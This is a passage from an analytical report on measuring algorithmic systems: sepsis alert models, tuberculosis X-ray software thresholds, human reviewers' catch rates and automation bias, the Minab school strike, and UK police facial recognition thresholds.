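| Scores counted | Area under the curve | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Alerted patients per true case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
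| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% | 6 |
| Only scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% | 12 |
| Only scores before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% | 20 |

The first row includes alerts about patients who already had sepsis. The second row still includes alerts about patients whom doctors had begun to treat. The system's first version also used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had already spotted the problem. In the last row, a patient with an alert was no more likely to have sepsis than the average patient (the base rate was 4.9%).

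That last result may understate the model's performance. Patients with sepsis met the criteria a median of five hours after admission, while the others stayed for a median of 86 hours, which gave the model much longer to raise a false alert about them. The model also had less information early in a stay. Even so, an alert after treatment has begun cannot make treatment start earlier, so a hospital that buys the model for that purpose should not count such an alert as a success.

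A system's measured accuracy also depends on the time window used to count an alert as correct. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston in 2023. The model's first version raised alerts in 7,183 visits. If an alert counts as correct only when sepsis follows within six hours, 550 were correct, giving a positive predictive value of 7.6% and a sensitivity of 14.7%. If sepsis at any point in the visit counts, 2,253 were correct, and the figures are 31.4% and 41.5%. In half of those 2,253 visits, the alert came after the sepsis had begun.

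Even the 14.7% sensitivity is generous, because it leaves out another 1,703 patients who had both an alert and sepsis, but not within the six hours. The calculation counts them as false alerts, not as sepsis cases. Counting them as cases the model failed to predict in time would lower the sensitivity to 550 out of 5,433, or about 10%.

At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions to the same visits, and for each one reported results at the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity:

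| Definition and main use | Visits with sepsis | Area under the curve | Positive predictive value | Alerted visits per true case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 (research) | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% | 9 |
| SEP-1 (reports on hospital quality) | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% | 15 |
| Adult Sepsis Event (public health tracking) | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% | 17 |

The model's area under the curve is highest under SEP-1, but staff would have to check many more patients to find each case than under Sepsis-3, mainly because fewer patients meet the SEP-1 definition. A hospital that had not chosen a definition in advance could report whichever figure it preferred.

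Definitions that depend on doctors' orders can also miss patients who had sepsis but were never treated for it, a limitation that Wong and colleagues note in their version of Sepsis-3. An alert could do the most good for these patients, but the sensitivity figure leaves them out. A hospital can look for them by asking doctors to review a random sample of records, including those of patients who had neither treatment nor an alert.

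### Counting the alerts for each true case

The number of alerts for each true case is one divided by the positive predictive value. Managers can use it to estimate how much work the system will create. If a hospital with 300 patient visits a day had the same alert rate as in the 2021 Michigan study, staff would need to check 54 patients each day, and six or seven of them would have sepsis. At ten minutes a patient, the checks would take nine hours.

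Counting each patient once can understate the number of alerts, because a system that recalculates its score every 15 minutes can raise many about the same person. Wong and colleagues tested the second version of a sepsis model on 227,091 visits at four US health systems, setting the threshold at each so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. When each patient was counted once, staff would have had to evaluate four to eight people per true case. When every score above the threshold was counted, there were 21 to 35 alerts per true case for sepsis due within 12 hours, and 24 to 69 for sepsis due within four.

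In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison at three Boston-area hospitals, where the second version ran silently without retraining. Counting by individual prediction instead of by patient raised the number of false alerts for each true one from 6 to 24 and lowered the area under the curve from 0.86 to 0.62. Both ways of counting are legitimate. Counting by patient suits a hospital that will put flagged patients on a watchlist, while counting by prediction suits one where every alert interrupts a nurse.

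Hospitals often mute a patient's alerts for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues found that muting for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining alerts were still false. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting, the area under the curve dropped to 0.53, barely better than chance. They suggest that when a patient who later develops sepsis sets off an early false alert, muting blocks the alert that would have come at the right time. A hospital that plans to mute alerts should therefore apply the same muting rule when it analyses its silent test.

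The second version performed better than the first at the four health systems. When both versions caught 60% of sepsis cases, the positive predictive value was 7% to 14% for the first and 13% to 26% for the second. Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025, and that more than 100 organisations were still using the first. Some of those still using the first could probably reduce their false alerts by upgrading, but they would need to test the second version on their own patients too.

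### Comparing the alerts with what staff already catch

An alert about a patient whom doctors are already treating creates work and adds little. In the 2021 Michigan study, 660 of the 843 patients the model correctly flagged had received antibiotics on time anyway. The other 183 had not, so there were about 38 alerts for each patient whose treatment the model might have sped up.

Epic cited the same 183 patients in the model's defence. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, quotes the company as saying that the model is meant to find patients who are harder to recognise, and that it would probably have identified these 183 in real time. Epic has a point, because treating one such patient sooner could justify the staff time. At ten minutes each, 38 alerts take a little over six hours, and Dutta and colleagues cite research linking each hour's delay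 in treating sepsis to a 4% rise in deaths. But the benefit depends on nurses still taking the alert seriously after 37 that changed nothing, and on the alert arriving early enough to help.

The second version does better on this comparison too. Wong and colleagues repeated their analysis using only scores from before the doctor first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, which is a blood test doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. The area under the curve fell only slightly, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90. Among the patients the model caught, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the doctor's first order, depending on which of the four systems was studied. At Mass General Brigham, excluding scores recorded after the first lactate order lowered the area from 0.89 to 0.75, so some of the model's apparent accuracy there still came from doctors' suspicions.

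None of these comparisons shows that patients are more likely to survive. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study suggesting that Epic's model improves survival. It found 44% lower odds of dying in hospital from sepsis after the alerts began, but it relied on billing codes and had no comparison group without alerts over the same period. Doctors who look harder for sepsis also find milder cases, which lowers the death rate among diagnosed patients even if treatment doesn't improve.

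### Choosing a local threshold

Epic also objected that the Michigan researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. The company said that doctors and nurses on the wards would need a higher one, and that each health system should set thresholds for each type of user. This advice is sound, but it does not excuse the first version's performance. According to Kamran and colleagues, Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8, and the hospital's own operations committee had chosen 6. At that threshold the model already missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and a higher one would have reduced false alerts but missed even more cases. The area under the curve was only 0.63, so no threshold would have worked very well.

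With the second version, the right threshold varies a great deal between hospitals. These are the results for the four systems that Wong and colleagues studied:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score that gives 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
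| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Sensitivity if those cases count as misses | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

Epic suggested 25 as a starting threshold to the hospitals that Tuttle and colleagues studied. At Michigan, that threshold would have caught fewer than 60% of the cases in the test. At Emory, it would have caught more than 60%, but with extra false alerts. Each health system had retrained the model on its own patients, which may be one reason the same score meant different things.

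The last two rows of the table matter when comparing the hospitals. Epic advises against relying on first-hour scores for patients who have no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour. Doctors had usually recognised these patients' infections already, so these are not misses in the ordinary sense. But a manager who reads "60% sensitivity" might expect the model to warn of 60% of all sepsis cases, and at Michigan it would have warned of 42%.

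Some of the variation comes from differences between patients. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals and more than 800,000 visits, the first version did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Very sick patients have abnormal test results for many reasons, which makes sepsis harder to pick out. The second version shows a similar pattern. At Mass General Brigham, its area under the curve for sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care. A hospital with a large cancer centre should therefore expect worse results than a seller's average.

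A single threshold can also work very differently for different patients in the same hospital. With the threshold at 25, Tuttle and colleagues found:

| Age | Base rate | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 0.7% | 35% | 99% |
| 34 to 69 | 2.7% | 59% | 91% |
| Over 69 | 7.0% | 67% | 68% |

The model wrongly flagged almost a third of the older patients without sepsis and missed about two thirds of the young patients with it. Only 54 young patients had sepsis, so the 35% sensitivity in that group is uncertain (the 95% interval runs from about 24% to 49%), but the difference between the age groups is too large to be chance. The hospital could lower the threshold for young patients without causing many false alerts, because the model's specificity for them is so high.

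After the silent test, the hospital can list the sensitivity, the alerts per true case and the daily workload at each possible threshold, and choose one by weighing the harm of a miss against that of a false alert. It should then check that threshold on a later batch of cases, because a threshold that looks best on one set of patients usually does so partly by chance and will tend to do a little worse on the next.

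Even when a model performs well at new hospitals, the alert threshold strongly affects how many cases it catches and how many alerts staff receive. In *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues tested Sepsis Watch, a model developed at Duke University in North Carolina, on 205,005 emergency visits in Ohio. The area under the curve was above 0.9 at all four sites. At the largest emergency department, a threshold of 0.1 caught nearly all the sepsis but produced 47 alerts per true case, while a threshold of 0.6 caught 84% with five alerts per true case. When the researchers set each site's threshold so that one alert in five was correct, sensitivity ranged from 76% at the largest department to 27% at a small standalone one. They recommend choosing the threshold after a silent trial in which front-line staff look at the flagged patients and say whether they were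 worth reviewing.

### Chest X-rays for tuberculosis

Unlike hospitals that buy a sepsis model, clinics that buy software for reading chest X-rays have official performance goals to compare it with. The software gives each X-ray a score for signs of tuberculosis, and people who score above the threshold have their sputum tested. The World Health Organization's minimum goals for this kind of triage, in people who already have symptoms, are 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. For screening people whether or not they have symptoms, the minimum specificity is 60%.

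The WHO recommends no threshold for the software and instead advises each programme to run a calibration study among the people it serves. *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters* is a toolkit for these studies. A programme can't copy a threshold from elsewhere because, according to the Stop TB Partnership, a score of 30 from one product does not mean the same chance of tuberculosis as a 30 from another, and even versions of the same product can differ.

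Researchers compared five products on X-rays of 3,927 adults in seven countries in Africa and Asia who had been coughing for at least two weeks. Sputum tests found tuberculosis in about 23% of them. The researchers used one threshold per product, set to catch 90% of cases overall. At those thresholds, CAD4TB (73.8%), qXR and INSIGHT CXR reached the 70% goal for specificity. DrAid reached 67.9% and Genki 64.8%.

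These averages hide large differences between countries. At its single threshold, CAD4TB's sensitivity ranged from 80% in Tanzania to 95.5%, and its specificity from 67% to 83.6%. It met both goals only in South Africa. With a separate threshold for each country, it also met them in Vietnam and Madagascar, where it had been catching more than 90% of cases and the threshold could be raised. It still fell short in Tanzania, where catching 90% of cases lowered the specificity to 47.6%. A local threshold can improve the balance between sensitivity and specificity for a population, but the software may be unable to meet both goals there at any threshold.

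Choosing another product can help more. This table shows the specificity that each group would get with its own threshold, set to catch 90% of that group's cases:

| Group | CAD4TB | Best of the five products |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 63.8% | 68.8% (INSIGHT CXR) |
| People in Tanzania | 47.6% | 64% (qXR) |
| People who had tuberculosis before | 58.2% | 58.2% (CAD4TB) |
| People with HIV | 46% | 53% (qXR) |

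The product with the best average was best for only one of these groups, so a clinic where many patients have HIV might reasonably buy a different one. The differences could be partly luck, because picking the best of five results in a small group favours whichever product happened to do well. The researchers also chose the thresholds and measured the results on the same people, which makes all the figures slightly too favourable.

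For screening, the largest recent test comes from Uganda. In *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025) used qXR on 52,835 people, most of whom did not have a cough. At the manufacturer's threshold of 0.5, they estimated a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 95%. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 raised the sensitivity to 90% and reduced the specificity to 84%, which meets the WHO's screening goals. It also raised the share of people who needed a sputum test from about 5% to 17%. People who scored between the two thresholds had a tuberculosis risk of just over 1%, so the programme would do somewhat fewer than 100 extra tests for each extra case it found.

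People who scored below 0.1 had no sputum test, so for the sensitivity figures Sung and colleagues assumed that 0.1% of them would have tested positive. If the true share was 0.3%, the lower threshold caught only about 75% of cases and fell well short of the goal. A programme can check this assumption by testing a random sample of low scorers.

Sung and colleagues also tried separate thresholds by age and sex. For everyone they tested to have at least a 2% chance of being positive, the threshold had to be 0.47 for men under 40 and 0.89 for women aged 40 and over. At the same specificity, the separate thresholds raised sensitivity only from 75.0% to 76.9%. A programme could reasonably decide that this gain is too small to justify using four thresholds.

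Other local conditions can matter more. *Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes*, from South Africa and Lesotho, reports that results varied with the make of X-ray machine, so a clinic should test the software on images from its own equipment. The software has also performed poorly in children. In *Contribution of artificial intelligence to the imaging diagnosis of pediatric pulmonary tuberculosis*, CAD4TB caught 34% of children whom doctors had diagnosed with a clinical scoring system, and 52% of those with laboratory confirmation. An earlier study in the Gambia found a sensitivity of 19%. A clinic that bought the software because of its results in adults could miss most children with tuberculosis.

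If no threshold meets the goals for some group, the clinic can compare using the software with testing everyone in that group. Suppose 20 of 100 patients with HIV have tuberculosis, and the software has 90% sensitivity and 46% specificity. Using it would save about 39 sputum tests and miss 2 cases. A clinic that can run 39 more tests should skip the software for these patients. A clinic short of tests may do better to keep the software and use the saved tests on people who would otherwise go untested.

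## Relying on human reviewers to catch the errors

Even a carefully chosen threshold leaves some wrong flags. Institutions often accept them because a person checks each flag before anyone acts on it. That is a good reason only if reviewers catch a large share of the errors. An institution can measure that share much as it measures the system's error rate.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a system raises 1,000 flags and 100 of them are wrong. If reviewers catch half of the wrong flags and confirm all the correct ones, they confirm 950 flags, of which 50, or about 5%, are wrong. In general,

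share of confirmed flags that are wrong = e × (1 − c) / (e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × k)

where e is the false discovery rate before review, c is the share of wrong flags that reviewers catch, and k is the share of correct flags that they confirm.

| What the reviewers do with the 1,000 flags | Correct flags confirmed | Wrong flags confirmed | Share of confirmed flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
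| Confirm everything | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Reject one flag in 20 at random | 855 | 95 | 10% |
| Catch half of the wrong flags | 900 | 50 | 5.3% |
| Catch half, but also reject a tenth of the correct flags | 810 | 50 | 5.8% |
| Catch nine tenths of the wrong flags | 900 | 10 | 1.1% |

The number of flags that staff overrule doesn't show whether review works, though managers sometimes cite it as proof. If 100 of 1,000 flags are wrong, reviewers who catch half of the wrong ones and reject no correct ones overrule 50 flags, but so do reviewers who reject one in 20 at random. Institutions can test reviewers better by mixing in flags they know to be wrong, then removing them before anyone acts on them. If reviewers catch 50 of 100 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate runs from about 40% to 60%, so in this example between 4.3% and 6.2% of confirmed flags would be wrong.

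The result gets worse if reviewers see only the evidence the system used. Suppose 60 of the 100 wrong flags come from faulty records and the other 40 come from the system misreading sound ones. Reviewers who look at the same records can recognise only the 40 misreadings. If they catch half of those, 8.2% of confirmed flags will be wrong. If they catch all 40, the figure is still 6.3%, and more time or care will not lower it.

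Reviewers who check only the cases a system flags cannot catch the ones it misses, and they can add to the misses by rejecting correct flags. If the system has a sensitivity of 90% and reviewers reject a tenth of its correct flags, the whole process has a sensitivity of 81%.

### What a reviewer needs

An office with 1,000 flags a month and one full-time reviewer has a little under ten minutes for each flag. If a proper check takes half an hour, the office needs either two more reviewers or fewer flags. Officers described 20-second reviews for Lavender. At that pace, one person could review 180 names an hour, with enough time to read each name and sex but hardly enough to investigate anything.

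Reviewers also need a source of information that the system did not use, such as a phone call to the claimant, a new photograph or a patient's own account. And they need the authority to reject a flag themselves. If they can only recommend rejection to a busy supervisor, many wrong flags will go through by default.

Even reviewers with all of these may confirm flags they doubt if overruling the system is risky for them. A reviewer who clears a claimant later found to be a fraudster can be blamed personally, but one who confirms a wrong flag can blame the software. Under the cost formula for thresholds, if a reviewer expects nine times as much trouble for wrongly clearing a person as for wrongly confirming a flag, the reviewer's safest course is to confirm every flag with more than a 10% chance of being right, even if the institution has set a threshold of 50%.

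A little extra work can also discourage reviewers from rejecting wrong outputs. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 people an annotation task with suggestions from an AI system. Participants who had to correct any suggestion they marked as wrong accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to mark it. An office that requires a written justification for overruling a flag, but not for confirming one, creates the same incentive. It could ask for a sentence of explanation in both cases.

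### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer despite evidence against it. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Each mammogram had a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers had made 12 of the next 40 suggestions wrong.

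| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The radiologists could see the mammogram and could have rated it without help, so a lack of information does not explain these results. Experience helped, but there were only five very experienced readers, and they still misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. If reviewers catch only 20% of errors, the 10% error rate in the worked example falls only to 8.2%. The experiment is several years old. No patient's health depended on the answers, so radiologists might be more careful in a clinic, but they might also be less careful, because a clinic's system would rarely be wrong as often as 12 times in 40.

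Training does not seem to remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI, which included how to evaluate its answers. Each doctor worked through six written cases with advice from a chatbot. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the doctors who received sound advice. Because only half of their cases contained an error, the loss on those cases was probably about twice the 12-point difference in the averages.

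Explaining a model's advice may not help reviewers much in catching its errors. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital clinicians on cases of acute respiratory failure. Without AI, their diagnoses were 73% accurate. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the advice came with images highlighting what the model had relied on, accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without AI. The highlighted areas sometimes had nothing to do with the disease, which should have warned the clinicians that something was wrong.

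*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach et al., 2025) reports a much smaller effect. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. Wrong advice overturned an initially correct estimate in 7% of cases, while overall performance improved. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it seemed to make them more serious. The 7% is not directly comparable with the radiologists' results because it counts only cases in which an expert abandoned a correct answer. Still, committing to an answer before seeing the system's may give reviewers some protection against its errors.

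Reviewers may also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images. The participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. An institution that measures its reviewers' catch rate when 10% of flags are wrong therefore cannot assume the same rate after an upgrade reduces wrong flags to 1%. For the same reason, a test with many planted errors may overstate the share of errors that reviewers catch in their ordinary work.

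Reviewers can also lose the ability to do a task unaided, which makes them worse at noticing when the software gets it wrong. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths called adenomas. In examinations without AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

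### When review helped

Reviewers sometimes catch a system's errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A software fault had made the county's risk model show some wrong scores. Staff did not know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow the model when its score was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval.

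These workers had advantages that many reviewers lack. They heard the caller's allegations, which the model did not use, and they could look up the family's records themselves. Deciding which reports to investigate had also been their job before the model was introduced. The fault was an accident, not a controlled experiment, but that makes the result more realistic because nobody was watching to see whether the workers would notice it.

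In the MASAI trial of breast screening, radiologists using AI found more cancers than two radiologists working without it, which is further evidence that people and software can work well together. But the trial did not measure how often the radiologists caught the software's mistakes, so it supports that particular division of work more than human review in general. In Michigan's automated search for unemployment fraud, decisions involving staff were wrong less often than fully automatic ones, but still very often.

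*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

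If 90% of a system's flags are correct and a reviewer working from the same file would judge only 80% of them correctly, the reviewer will be right more often by always agreeing with the system. Deferring is therefore reasonable for each reviewer, but it means the review catches no errors. Reviewers add something mainly when they know things the system doesn't, so an institution may gain more by giving them another source of evidence than by telling them to be more sceptical.

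### Does a reviewer excuse a bad system?

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argues that requiring human review can do harm. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee such algorithms. He argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect, citing evidence that they defer to wrong advice and often overrule good advice. He also argued that the policies then legitimise systems that governments should not be using, because officials can answer any complaint about errors by saying that a person makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, that person takes the blame instead of those who bought or built the system.

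Relying on human reviewers to catch errors can lead to more wrongful accusations. Suppose a welfare office will accept at most 3% wrong flags, but 10% of its system's flags are wrong. The office assumes that reviewers will catch 80% of the errors, which would leave 2.2% of confirmed flags wrong, so it approves the system. If reviewers catch only half the errors, 5.3% of confirmed flags are wrong. The office would have rejected the system if it had not counted on the reviewers.

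Poor review is still better than none if the institution would have used the system anyway. That argument fails where the promise of review persuaded someone to approve the system, as in the example. The Allegheny study supports a stronger argument for human review, that some reviewers do the job well. Green can accept this because he doesn't want to ban human review. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that their form of review works, before the public and its representatives approve the algorithm. Gathering that evidence takes time, during which people continue to suffer from the errors of the old process. But an office can plant 100 known errors in a few weeks of silent testing, so the delay seems a weak reason to skip the measurement.

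Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, point out that correcting errors is only one reason to involve a person. A person can also explain a decision, take responsibility for it, or treat someone with a respect that software cannot offer. They want lawmakers to say which of these roles the person is meant to play and to provide the conditions for it. These other roles are good reasons to keep a person involved even if that person catches few errors, but they do not justify accepting a higher error rate, because they do not correct wrong decisions.

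Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias and overrule the output. Institutions that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For systems that identify people by their faces, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions allowed for police and border control. If each person independently caught half of the errors, two checks would reduce the 10% in the worked example to 2.7%. The real reduction is likely to be smaller, because two people comparing the same pair of blurred photographs would probably make many of the same mistakes. The Act sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

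### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) puts the dead at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. Palantir's targeting software, the Maven Smart System, helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war.

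The Pentagon has investigated the attack but had not released its findings by 26 November, according to O'Connor. DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, cites an October Bloomberg report that officials intended to withhold the findings until after the November elections. He adds that the Trump administration had still not admitted to carrying out the attack. Most of what follows therefore comes from unnamed officials, who may have reasons to blame one another, the software or its maker.

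The accounts agree that the intelligence was out of date. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a base of the Revolutionary Guard, part of Iran's armed forces. According to Just Security, satellite images show that the school became physically separate from the base between 2013 and 2016, with a fence, bright paint and playgrounds. The Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building a military target. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) explains that some analysts had noticed the changes, but the information never reached the main targeting database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, likewise describes an analyst's overlooked note and computer systems that did not exchange information.

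The accounts differ on AI's role. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, reports that officials involved in the inquiry listed over-reliance on the technology among several preventable failures. Chennamkulath reports the same, along with compressed timelines, but both articles rely on the same Bloomberg investigation, so they count as one source on this point.

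An earlier article, Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who said the base had probably been on a list of fixed targets that people had compiled over decades. They said the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. Human reviewers would have looked at the target again in the day or two before the strike, but unless they compared new satellite images with old ones, they would have had little reason to doubt the label. Albergotti argues that AI might have prevented the mistake, because software can compare images for changes, and a simple internet search would have turned up the school.

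These explanations are compatible, since people could have created the outdated record and others could have trusted it too readily because it reached them through sophisticated software. But no public evidence shows that a reviewer approved this target because a machine recommended it, so it is premature to call the strike a case of automation bias.

One report suggests a different failure, in which people override a correct warning. Cohen writes in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (CNN) that senior commanders bypassed warnings in their databases that intelligence on possible targets was severely out of date. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026), which relays CNN's reporting,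 adds that the alerts were built into the software used to develop targets. If this is right, better training in when to distrust a machine would not have helped, because the software's warning was correct and people with the authority to act on it chose to go ahead.

The law of war requires all feasible precautions, and Human Rights Watch argues that the reliance on outdated intelligence shows a failure to take them. Whether another check was feasible depends mainly on whether there was time for one. There may have been little time during the first day of strikes, but a fixed site that had been on a list for years could have been checked again long before the war began.

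### Why a test would miss a stale record

Measuring the targeting software's error rate against the intelligence database would not have revealed the problem in Minab. Suppose an army checks 1,000 sites that its software proposed as targets against the database. The database lists 990 of them as military, so the measured error rate is 1%. If 30 of those 990 records are out of date and the buildings are now schools or homes, the true rate is 4%. The test counts all 30 as correct because it measures only whether the software agrees with the database. A human reviewer who checks the same records will also confirm all 30.

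The army could find these errors by checking a random sample of sites against recent images and public sources, but the result would describe the database only on the day of the check. An accurate check in 2012 would have found a military site at Minab, and the record would have become wrong later without any change in the software. The result would also be an average, so the army could know that 4% of its targets are wrong without knowing which ones.

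Stale records therefore need a separate control. Each record can show when someone last confirmed it with new evidence, and the software can stop proposing a site once that date is too old. At half an hour each, rechecking 1,000 sites would take 500 hours, or about 13 working days for five people. The age limit could be shorter for sites near homes and schools, where a change of use is more likely and a mistake would kill more people.

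Commanders could still waive such a limit, as they reportedly waived the warnings before the strike. An army can make that harder by requiring a named officer to record a reason for each site, instead of letting someone dismiss the warnings for a whole list at once. It also has to tell reviewers about the mistakes they let through. Cohen's sources said that US Central Command, which runs the war, had restricted access to the investigators' findings on Minab, although those findings could have helped the officers still choosing targets.

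## Changing the threshold after the system is in use

An institution can choose a threshold on good evidence and test the system at that setting, then undo that work by changing the threshold. Lowering it is quick and immediately gives staff the extra flags they wanted. The extra errors fall mostly on people outside the institution, who seldom know what the threshold is. The Israeli army reportedly lowered Lavender's threshold when it was short of targets, and British police forces had a threshold lowered in 2024 because they wanted more leads. Enough evidence has been published to examine the British decision in detail.

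### Searching custody photographs

UK police use retrospective facial recognition to identify suspects in pictures from CCTV, phones and doorbell cameras. Software compares each picture with photographs police took of people in custody, and returns the most similar ones that score above a threshold. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says the national database holds about 19 million of these photographs, and that forces run about 25,000 searches a month. Anyone whose photograph is in the database can become a suspect because of a false match.

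Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned in September 2024 of a review that had found the software produced more incorrect matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold. It reversed the order the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer "investigative leads". The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%.

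The council acknowledged in its documents that the higher threshold greatly reduced the bias, but also recorded a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". Home Office tests in 2022 had already found more false positives among women than men, and differences between racial groups.

### What the laboratory measured

The review came from the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports its test of the software, made by the company Cognitec. The researchers used photographs of 401 people recruited from police cadets and from agencies for actors and extras. Some of the pictures were posed like custody photographs, and others were selfies or ordinary snapshots. They searched for these people among about 180,000 real custody photographs, divided equally between Asian, Black and white men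 and women.

In 3,513 searches, the database contained a photograph of the person, so the software should have found it. In another 3,914 searches, the database had no photograph of the person, so any match above the threshold was false. The false positive rate here is the share of those 3,914 searches that returned at least one person.

| Threshold | Right person found | False positive rate, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
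|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

Each reduction in the threshold adds fewer correct matches than the one before and more false positives. Going from 0.85 to 0.80 finds the right person in another 1.6% of searches and adds 2.5 percentage points to the false positive rate. Going from 0.75 to 0.70 finds the right person in only another 0.3% of searches and adds 19.5 points to the false positive rate. Someone who lowers the threshold a little at a time and checks only whether the software finds more suspects will see an improvement every time.

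At 0.80 the false positive rate for Black men was only 0.4%, so nearly all the false matches among Black subjects involved women. The rate was also higher for people aged 21 to 29 (5.2%) than for those over 41 (0.1%).

Wilding and Boffey report that false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women at some settings. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, but the ratio is unreliable. The test included 168 white people, with about ten searches each, so a rate of 0.04% amounts to roughly one false match. One more or one fewer would change the ratio greatly. The rate for Black women is also uncertain, because only 60 took part and the same person often produced several false matches. The laboratory's standard error of 2.6 percentage points implies a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 15%.

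Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false matches but made miss rates differ between racial groups. The software found the right person in 97.9% of searches for Asian subjects, 91.3% for white subjects and 86.9% for Black subjects. On this test, 0.85 looks like the best compromise, because sensitivity was only slightly lower than at 0.80 and the differences in false positive rates between groups were not statistically significant.

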